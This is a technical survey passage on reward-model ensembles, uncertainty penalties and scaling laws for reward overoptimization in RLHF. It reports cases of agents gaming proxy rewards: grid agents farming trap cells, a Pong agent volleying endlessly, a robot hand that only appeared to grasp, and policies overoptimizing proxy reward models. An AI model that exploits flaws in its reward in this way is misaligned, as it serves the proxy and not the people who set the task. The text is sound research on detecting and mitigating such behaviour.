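In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied ensembles to the reward itself. They trained simulated robots and Atari players without access to the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which was better, or that the two were equal or impossible to compare. The reward predictor was a neural network that scored each moment of a clip, and the sum of these scores was the clip's strength in the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy trained on the predicted reward while the predictor kept learning from labels on clips of the policy's new behaviour.

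There were three predictors in most experiments. Each one trained on its own bootstrap resample of the comparisons, with a fraction $1/e$ (about 37%) of the data held out to check for overfitting. The reward for an observation $o$ and an action $a$ was the average of the three after separate normalization:

$$\hat r(o,a) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\hat r_k(o,a) - m_k}{s_k},$$

where $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of predictor $k$'s scores. Subtracting $m_k$ removes each predictor's arbitrary zero point. Dividing by $s_k$ matters for the average, because a predictor whose scores happened to spread ten times as widely as the others' would otherwise decide nearly every reward alone.

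The group also allowed for careless labellers by assuming a 10% chance that any answer was random. Training therefore uses $0.9P + 0.05$, where $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of the labeller's choice. This caps the loss from a single comparison at $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3. Without the cap, a mistaken answer on a pair whose scores differ by 10 would give a loss of about 10 and move the predictor a long way towards the mistake.

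### Choosing what to ask

For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 and the labour for 5,000 labels about $36, at the US minimum wage. To get more from each label, they drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, used each of three predictors to forecast which clip a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs whose forecasts had the highest variance. This method leaves out pairs that all three predictors rate as even, which is sensible if the clips really are equally good.

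To test the rule of choosing by disagreement, the group replaced it with random choice and kept the three predictors. They also tried a single predictor, again with random choice, because disagreement requires more than one. The robot tests used 700 simulated labels and five runs per variant, and the Atari tests used 5,500 labels and three runs. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement did worse than random choice.

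Christiano and colleagues called their rule for choosing questions a crude approximation and thought a better one would estimate how useful each answer would be. For example, predictors may disagree strongly about which of two ways of lying on the floor is better for a walking robot, but a label on that pair is wasted if the policy is about to learn to stand. So the founding experiment with reward ensembles gives little support for choosing questions by disagreement, at least with three small networks.

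The timing of the labels mattered more. In another variant, the predictors learned only from comparisons collected at the beginning of training. When the policy moved on to behaviour that those comparisons did not cover, the predictors captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. Fresh labels on the policy's current behaviour prevented this, but averaging several predictors did not.

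In these experiments, the policy trained on the average of the predictors' outputs, so disagreement among them did not affect the reward. Two moments with the same average earned the same reward, even if the predictors agreed on one and disagreed on the other.

### Disagreement as a bonus

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, put the disagreement into the reward with a positive sign. At training step $t$, the agent in state $s$ earns for action $a$

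$$r_t(s,a) = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s,a) + \beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s,a), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t,$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over three reward predictors and $\rho$ sets how fast the bonus fades. An early policy therefore seeks out behaviour on which the predictors differ. Clips of that behaviour then become available for labelling, and the labels should bring the predictors into line. Later in training, the agent mostly follows the mean. All three networks learned from the same comparisons, in different random batches, and each kept its outputs between −1 and 1, so that none could drift off on a scale of its own.

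The tests added the bonus to an existing algorithm, PEBBLE, and used robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. A script replaced the human teacher and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final success rate over five runs.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
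| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1 ± 0 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.8 ± 0.08 | 0.9 ± 0.14 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1 ± 0 |

The bonus never hurt performance in these rows, but the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Four runs that always succeed and one that always fails give exactly 0.8 ± 0.4, so the improvement on Sweep Into with 10,000 comparisons could be due to a single run. The learning curves are better evidence, since the bonus sped up learning more than three other exploration methods did. Those methods reward the agent for novel states or surprising transitions.

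An uncertainty bonus depends on someone continuing to provide labels. If the labels stopped, the predictors would still disagree wherever they disagreed at that point, and any remaining bonus would reward the agent for going there.

### Disagreement as a penalty

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as logs from a robot, without acting in the world. One approach is to learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and to train the policy on its predictions. The model is unreliable far from the recorded data, and a policy trained to maximise reward will find places where the model wrongly predicts a good outcome.

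The usual defence was to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, much as the KL penalty keeps a language model close to its starting point. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, wanted the agent to be able to leave the data where the model was probably right. They trained it on the penalized reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ is an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action.

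Their argument for this formula starts from the gap between the return (the total discounted reward) that a policy earns in the model and the return it earns in the real environment. Let $\hat T$ be the learned dynamics, $T$ the true dynamics, $V$ the policy's value function in the real environment and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. For one step, the model overrates the next state by

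$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T(s,a)}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}[V(s')].$$

Yu and colleagues show that the real return equals the discounted sum of $r - \gamma G$ over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. $G$ cannot be computed because $V$ is unknown, but it can be bounded. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, $|V|$ is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so $|G|$ is at most that number times the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of next states. If the bound $u$ replaces the distance and $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, a policy's real return is at least as high as its penalized return in the model.

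The guarantee requires a large penalty even when the error bound is small. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, $\lambda$ is 99, so an error bound of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward, nearly the maximum for one step. The guarantee also requires $u$ to be a true upper bound, but in practice Yu and colleagues used a heuristic. They reported better results than earlier offline methods on a standard benchmark and on two tasks that required behaviour outside the data.

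According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), Yu and colleagues tried only an aleatoric measure, the largest spread that any member of their ensemble predicted for the next state. This heuristic is easy to mistake for ensemble disagreement, since the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in methods of this type as typically epistemic and estimated from disagreement. Lu and colleagues tested disagreement measures in the same algorithm in 2022. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) presents a version that penalizes epistemic uncertainty and applies the approach to physical robots.

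In all of these methods, $u$ measures uncertainty about the dynamics, and the derivation takes the reward function as given. If a robot's logs contain thousands of crossings of a lava field and its model predicts each one perfectly, $u$ and the penalty are near zero there, even if nobody decided whether the robot should be on the lava. The variance-penalty rule for language models has the same form, but it subtracts uncertainty about the reward, and the lower bound that Yu and colleagues proved does not apply to it.

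### A posterior over the last layer

A real posterior over rewards is feasible if most of the network stays fixed. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) first trained a network to compress Atari frames into a short list of features. They then froze it and treated the reward as a weighted sum of those features, so that only the weights $w$ were uncertain. Let $\Phi_i$ be the features of demonstration $i$, summed over its length. Given a set $D$ of judgements, each saying that demonstration $j$ is better than demonstration $i$, the posterior is

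$$P(w\mid D) \propto P(w)\prod_{(i,j)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_j}}{e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_i}+e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_j}}.$$

Each denominator covers only the two demonstrations being compared, while the normalizing constant in inverse reward design covers every proxy reward the designer could have written. Testing a candidate $w$ therefore takes a few multiplications and no planning. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from the posterior in about five minutes on a laptop.

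With that many samples, one can estimate how badly a policy might do. Suppose policy A earns 8 under 90% of the sampled rewards and −20 under the other 10%, while policy B earns 4 under all of them. A has the better average, 5.2 against 4, but at the fifth percentile A earns −20 and B still earns 4, so a risk-averse user would choose B. Brown and colleagues used such low percentiles to rank policies and detect reward hacking. In a companion paper from the same year, *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik optimized policies for an objective that balances the average return against the average over the worst cases.

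The posterior can't represent uncertainty about differences that the frozen features leave out. If the feature network produces the same features for two situations, all 100,000 samples give them the same reward.

### Discounting an untrustworthy reward

Later work with small simulated agents has returned to the idea of lowering rewards where models disagree, explicitly to reduce reward hacking. In the main experiment of Singha's preprint *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (April 2026), an agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 10 and loses 0.1 for each step. Some cells are traps, which give 4 in the reward that the agent sees but are penalized in the true reward. An ordinary learner soon finds that visiting a trap repeatedly earns more reward than reaching the goal.

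Singha's agent has five value estimates, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_m$, and reward scores from three simulated annotators, with standard deviation $\sigma_h$. It ranks its actions by

$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1+\lambda\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)},$$

with $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. An action with an estimated value of 10 keeps that score if nobody disagrees, and drops to 3.3 if both standard deviations are 1.

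On a 10-by-10 grid with three traps, a standard learner visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes, and the discounting agent visited them 274 times, 93.6% fewer. Three algorithms that constrain the policy or hold down its value estimates did no better than the standard learner. Average observed reward was 165.87 for the standard learner and 1.23 for the discounting agent. Singha calls the low figure intentional, and most of the lost reward came from the traps. But a direct walk to the goal takes 18 steps and earns about 8, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the discounting agent often failed to get there.

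The results on the 6-by-6 grid are hard to reconcile. The agent's true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the ordinary learner. An agent that takes 40 steps without touching a trap or the goal would get exactly −4.0. The observed return was 9.1, about what a short route to the goal would give. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the true and observed returns, but these figures differ by 13.1.

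The tests that removed one component at a time are more informative. On the small grid, the ordinary learner hit the trap 16.2 times, and computing both uncertainties without acting on them reduced this only to 13.5. Discounting for uncertainty in the value estimates alone gave 4 hits, discounting for disagreement among the annotators alone gave 9, and doing both gave about 0. The annotators' contribution was partly built into the experiment, because Singha made one of them five times as noisy on traps as elsewhere. Disagreement among the value estimates tended to fade as the agent became familiar with the grid, as one would expect, since the trap gave the same reward of 4 on every visit.

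Dividing by the uncertainty also brings back the zero-point problem that Hadfield-Menell encountered in 2017. Singha proves that the score falls as uncertainty rises, but only for positive values. An action worth −4 scores −1.3 when both standard deviations are 1, so among actions with negative values, the rule favours the more uncertain ones. Adding a constant to every value estimate could change which action the agent takes.

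Singha also tested the method on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. On Walker2d, standard algorithms reached returns of about 350, while the discounting agent's return stayed near 110. Singha counts this as a success because a separately trained reference policy, penalized for jerky joint movements, averaged 108.3. The comparison depends on the quality of that reference policy, since a robot that had simply learned to walk faster would also exceed its return.

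In a small grid environment, the experimenter places the traps and can count every visit, so the grid is a fair test of whether discounting changes behaviour when the warning signal is present. It cannot show that the signal will be present when nobody has arranged it. Singha's method assumes that the reward error is larger where the models or the annotators disagree more, so, like other ensemble methods, it misses errors that all the members share.

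## Overoptimization measured, and a first negative result for ensembles (2022)

Singha had a list of the traps in the grid, but nobody has one for a language model's reward model. Finding the traps by asking people is expensive, because it takes many labels to estimate how strongly people prefer one response to another, and a study of overoptimization has to repeat that estimate as the policy changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of people.

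### A model in place of the labellers

The large model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. Gao and colleagues call it the gold reward model and define its score as the true reward in the experiment.

They began with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy fine-tuned on answers written by people. The policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they held out for testing. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. These models are proxies for the gold model, just as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for its human labellers. They optimized against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as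 the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew. They shifted both scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

One prompt in the paper asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The table shows the response that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked from n samples.

| n | Chosen response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
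| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado full of debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as n increases. The gold score fluctuates on a single question, but its average over many questions rises smoothly to a peak and then falls.

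### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the averages. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$, the gold score $R$ follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and each proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score climbs at first and $\beta$ how soon it turns down.

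Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$. A caption in the paper gives the maximum best-of-n score as $\alpha/2\beta$, apparently by mistake.

With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 0.8 when $d = 2$. This is a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 samples. Choosing from 22,000 samples raises $d$ to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.6, about the same as choosing from six. For reinforcement learning, invented coefficients of $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$ give a peak gold score of 0.74 at $d = e^2$, or about 7.4, which is a divergence of about 55.

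Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, a divergence of about 6. They then ran n up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. Their formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right very close to the start. The alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which grows roughly linearly with $d$.

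Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or loss in gold score. KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods because a policy can change a lot in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, while a small, targeted change can affect them greatly. When the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold peak.

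### What moved the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size while $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, so the extra parameters mostly delayed the fall in gold score.

Gao and colleagues connect the coefficients with two ways in which a measure can fail when people optimize it. In one, the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and picking high proxy scores partly picks lucky noise. If both parts are normally distributed with mean zero, a response with proxy score $\hat x$ has an expected gold score of

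$$\hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

When the variances are equal, the policy gets half the reward that the proxy predicts. Its reward still rises as the predicted reward rises, so noise of this kind cannot produce a peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn, and so most of $\beta$, to distribution shift, which an ensemble's disagreement might detect.

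More comparisons also raised the gold score, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Their loss was 0.686 at 2,000 comparisons, against 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

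The KL penalty, although common in practice, raised the policy's proxy score at any given divergence without improving its gold score. In this set-up, the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. They also note that their algorithm already implicitly penalizes moving away from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift. They did not know why this implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit one.

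They also used the formula to predict the effect of training a new reward model on fresh labels at intervals. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the policy covers the total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, the final gold score rises by $\beta d\log k$. With the invented coefficients above, two stages would add about 0.5 and four stages about 1.0, so each extra stage adds less than the one before. The team did not run this experiment, but the prediction agrees with what happened to Christiano's Atari players, which needed labels on their current behaviour.

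### What a gold model can stand for

A gold model can provide any number of consistent labels at almost no cost, so an experimenter can keep optimizing a policy long after it starts getting worse and know exactly when that happened. The gold model is a fair stand-in for the labelling process, and the experiment measures how far a copy's scores depart from the gold model's as a policy is optimized against the copy.

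The gold model cannot capture the gap between what people want and what they label. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback only to look as though it was grasping a ball. The labels were wrong there, and a gold model trained on such labels would be wrong in the same way. In the table, the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, so the experiment counts the best of 30,000 answers as an improvement, though most people would say that the sponge answers the riddle.

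The gold model and its proxies also shared an architecture, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to human labels. Their labels lacked the noise of human ones, since the response with the higher gold score always won. They did not expect their experiments to show a policy deliberately manipulating its reward model, because the models of 2022 were too weak to do so, and they therefore advised caution in extrapolating from the results.

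### Later tests of the curves

Later experiments have produced curves of the same shape. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), though for best-of-n they had to add 25% label noise before overoptimization became easy to see. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied direct alignment, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), they used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. *RePO* (2025) replaces $d$ in the formula with the average margin between preferred and rejected responses. A two-parameter curve that rises and falls is flexible, so these fits are better evidence for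 the shape than for its cause.

The finding on policy size looks weaker. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that it is based on only two sizes, and that under direct alignment a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

The largest revision concerns data, where Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simplified problem in which each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy trained on $M$ comparisons with a divergence of at most $K$ can then improve on the starting model by at most

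$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons mention at most $2M$ responses, and the policy has learned nothing about the rest. The best of $m$ normal draws exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, so the data can support only that much gain however hard one optimizes. It follows that the divergence allowed in training should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Leaving $p$ and the constants aside, squaring the dataset from 600 to 360,000 comparisons doubles the divergence worth spending and raises the ceiling by a factor of about 1.4.

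Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A linear fit in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it was slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better for the larger proxies. The returns from buying more labels shrink very fast, but the exact formula is less certain.

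Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Their smallest dataset therefore covered only two prompts, and some of the gain from more comparisons may have come from more varied prompts. Instead of training a policy, they chose among sampled responses or reweighted them to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The gold model supplied all the labels.

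### An ensemble copied from one pretrained model

Seven months before the scaling laws appeared, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* whether an ensemble of language reward models can identify its own errors. They wanted to use the ensemble to choose which responses people should label, an aim that later work pursued with other estimates of uncertainty. They also hoped to use it for cautious reinforcement learning in place of the KL penalty, which may hold a policy back on tasks far from its original training.

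To build each member, they copied a small pretrained language model, replaced its final layer with a randomly initialized one that returned a single score, and fine-tuned the whole network on human comparisons. The members differed in the initial weights of their final layers and in their data, because each comparison had an even chance of being counted twice or left out for each member. The roughly 93,000 training comparisons came from an earlier project in which people had judged machine-written summaries of Reddit posts.

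In the labelling test, the algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one its selection rule ranked highest, until it had 4,096 labels. One rule picked the comparison on which the ensemble members' predictions varied most. Another picked a member at random and chose the comparison that member scored highest. A third used no ensemble and picked the comparison whose predicted outcome was closest to fifty-fifty, which tends to select pairs with no clear winner. Over five runs, none of the rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice. Christiano and colleagues had used much the same variance rule on robots and Atari games, and by Gleave and Irving's count it helped in about three quarters of the tasks.

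### How well disagreement tracked error

The failure could have come from poor uncertainty estimates, a poor rule for using them, or comparisons that were all about equally informative. To test the first possibility, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth, much as Gao and colleagues later did with their gold model. Unlike the gold model, it gave noisy labels, drawn at random according to its predicted probabilities. Gleave and Irving therefore knew exactly how noisy each comparison was, and any gap between the ensemble's predictions and that model's was the ensemble's own error.

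They then ranked the comparisons by this error and by the members' disagreement. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.25 for three members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members. Even that accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. Giving the members different data helped slightly, but within the margin of error.

The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated. When it gave one summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred that summary about 70% of the time. But good calibration doesn't ensure that a model can identify which of its predictions are wrong, and a warning signal has to do that.

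Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike. The 2016 ensembles varied because their members started from different random weights, but these members began as copies of one pretrained model and differed at first only in the last layer. Fine-tuning keeps most of what the pretrained model has learned, which is why it needs few labels and also why the copies stay similar. They proposed pretraining several smaller models separately, building uncertainty into pretraining, or using ensembles of thousands of members, which would need more efficient methods. They tested none of these, so their explanation was a conjecture. It is plausible, though, because *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* later reported that the pretraining seed heavily influences the resulting policies.

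The test also covered only one task, with models of at most about 1.3 billion parameters. The 417-million-parameter reward model used for the labelling test agreed with human labellers only about 62% of the time, even when trained on all the data. With labels that noisy, there may have been little to gain from choosing comparisons cleverly.

### Disagreement as a training penalty

Gleave and Irving proposed cautious reinforcement learning but did not test it, and their result does not settle whether it would work. They measured disagreement on existing summaries. Training a policy to get high scores leads to much stranger responses, on which even similar ensemble members might disagree. A penalty for disagreement also does not have to rank every error correctly. It has to catch enough of the badly overrated responses that training no longer favors them. But the penalty would miss errors that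 all the members share, and copies of one model probably share many.

The gold model made it possible to test whether penalizing disagreement between reward models helps. A KL penalty had only stopped the policy earlier on the same gold-score curve. To do better, a disagreement penalty would have to raise the gold score above the peak reached by optimizing against a single reward model.

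## Rules for combining several reward models into one cautious score

A policy trains on one score per reply, so a developer with ten reward models needs a rule for combining their scores. Suppose the models score three replies to the same prompt. All ten give a plain reply +0.5. Eight give a suspect reply +2, and the other two give it −3. The suspect reply may contain a dangerous mistake that only those two models learned to mark down, or it may be a good answer that they score too low. The scores are the same in both cases. The third reply, a decoy, exploits a flaw in only two of the models, which give it +5 while the other eight give it 0.

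In the table, $\hat\mu$ is the mean of the ten scores and $\hat\sigma$ is their standard deviation, which is 2 for both the suspect reply and the decoy.

| Rule | Formula | Plain | Suspect | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\hat\mu$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Median | middle score | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | $\hat\mu-\hat\sigma$ | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Variance penalty, weight 0.5 | $\hat\mu-0.5\,\hat\sigma^2$ | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
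| Worst case | $\min_i r_i$ | 0.5 | −3.0 | 0.0 |

The mean and the median score the suspect reply higher than the plain one, and the other three rules score the plain reply higher. If all ten models had given the suspect reply +2, every rule would have returned +2.

### What each rule assumes

The mean is a good estimate if the members' errors tend to cancel. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares the mean with the worst-case and variance-penalty rules and does not count it as cautious, because a single member that badly overrates a response can pull up the average, which is how the decoy beats the plain reply.

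The median is reliable when most members are right. It rejects the decoy, but it would give the suspect reply +2 even if the two low scores were −300.

Subtracting a measure of spread penalizes disagreement in either direction. The suspect reply and the decoy therefore get the same score, although the minority scores the suspect reply lower than the majority does and the decoy higher. The two spread rules agree in the table only because $\hat\sigma$ and $0.5\,\hat\sigma^2$ are equal when $\hat\sigma = 2$. At a standard deviation of 0.5 the variance penalty is 0.125, a quarter of the other penalty, and at 4 it is 8, twice as large. The variance rule thus penalizes small disagreements less than the standard deviation rule does, and large ones more. Its weight also needs tuning. In the example, any weight above 0.125 puts the suspect reply below the plain one, and any weight above 1 puts it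 below −3, the lowest score any member gave.

The worst-case rule gives a response the minimum of its members' scores, so it overrates the response only if every member does. It has no weight to tune, but the number of members has a similar effect, because an additional member can lower the minimum but never raise it. A single faulty member that underrates good answers is also enough to give them low scores. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the minimum with the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, and found the minimum generally inferior.

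### Scores without a common zero

Most of these rules compare scores across models. This is risky with models trained on preferences, because each model can add its own arbitrary constant $C(x)$ to its scores for each prompt $x$.

Suppose model A scores two replies 2 and 0, and model B scores them −5 and −4. Model A rates the first reply higher by 2 points, and model B rates the second higher by 1 point.

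| | Model A | Model B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply, raw | 2 | −5 | −5 |
| Second reply, raw | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| First reply, centred | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second reply, centred | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

With the raw scores, the worst-case rule picks the second reply. Model B's scores happen to be lower for both replies, so the minimum is always model B's score. Once each model's pair of scores is centred at zero, the rule picks the first reply, where the less favourable model's score is only half a point below that model's average. The variance penalty with weight 0.5 also switches from the second reply to the first. The mean score is 0.5 higher for the first reply, with or without centring.

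Eisenstein and colleagues remove the constants with their penalty on the square of the two scores' sum. Written as a loss to minimize, their objective for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big) \;+\; \eta\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

with a small positive $\eta$. (The published version adds the square to a log-likelihood that training maximizes, which would push the sum away from zero, so the sign is presumably a slip.) Adding $C$ to both scores changes only the second term, which is smallest when $C$ is minus half the sum. For model A that means subtracting 1, and for model B adding 4.5, which gives the centred rows of the table.

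The zero point for each prompt is then roughly the average quality of the responses that labellers compared. Worst-case planning for Hadfield-Menell's cautious robot also required a similar reference point. Models that learn from labels on single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, have no free constant, so they need no correction.

### An adversary who pays for pessimism

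Researchers proposed these rules as heuristics, with little guidance on which to prefer or how to set the weight. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of them from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random variable with distribution $p$. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score the same probability. They then imagine an adversary who replaces $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$ but must pay $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

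$$\tilde r = \min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

To find the best $Q$, set the derivative with respect to $Q(r)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\nu$ that keeps the probabilities summing to one:

$$r+\beta\big(\log Q(r)+1-\log p(r)\big)-\nu=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C},\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The adversary multiplies the probability of each score by $e^{-r/\beta}$, which is larger for lower scores. It follows that $\log(Q^*/p) = -r/\beta-\log C$, so the adversary's payment is $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]-\beta\log C$. The expected reward cancels from the total, which leaves

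$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

For the suspect reply at $\beta=1$, $C$ is $0.8e^{-2}+0.2e^{3}$, or about 4.13, and the effective reward is −1.42. The adversary raises the probability of the score −3 from 20% to 97%, which lowers the expected reward to −2.87. The penalty for this change adds back 1.45.

### Mean, worst case and variance penalty from one formula

As $\beta$ grows, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the distribution much, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary moves all the probability to the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. If $m$ of the $K$ members share the lowest score, the effective reward for small $\beta$ is approximately $\min_i r_i-\beta\log(m/K)$. For the suspect reply at $\beta=0.25$, this is $-3-0.25\log 0.2$, or −2.60.

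The variance penalty is exact if $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ is then $\exp(-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, and so

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The weight on the variance is $1/(2\beta)$. For other distributions, the variance rule gives only the first terms of a series. The next term is $\kappa_3/(6\beta^2)$, where $\kappa_3$ is the third central moment, a measure of lopsidedness. This term is negative for the suspect reply, which has its outliers at the low end, and positive for the decoy. The variance rule gives both the same score at every $\beta$ because they have the same mean and variance.

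| $\beta$ | Weight on the variance | Variance rule, either reply | Exact, suspect | Exact, decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.42 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −7.00 | −2.60 | 0.06 |

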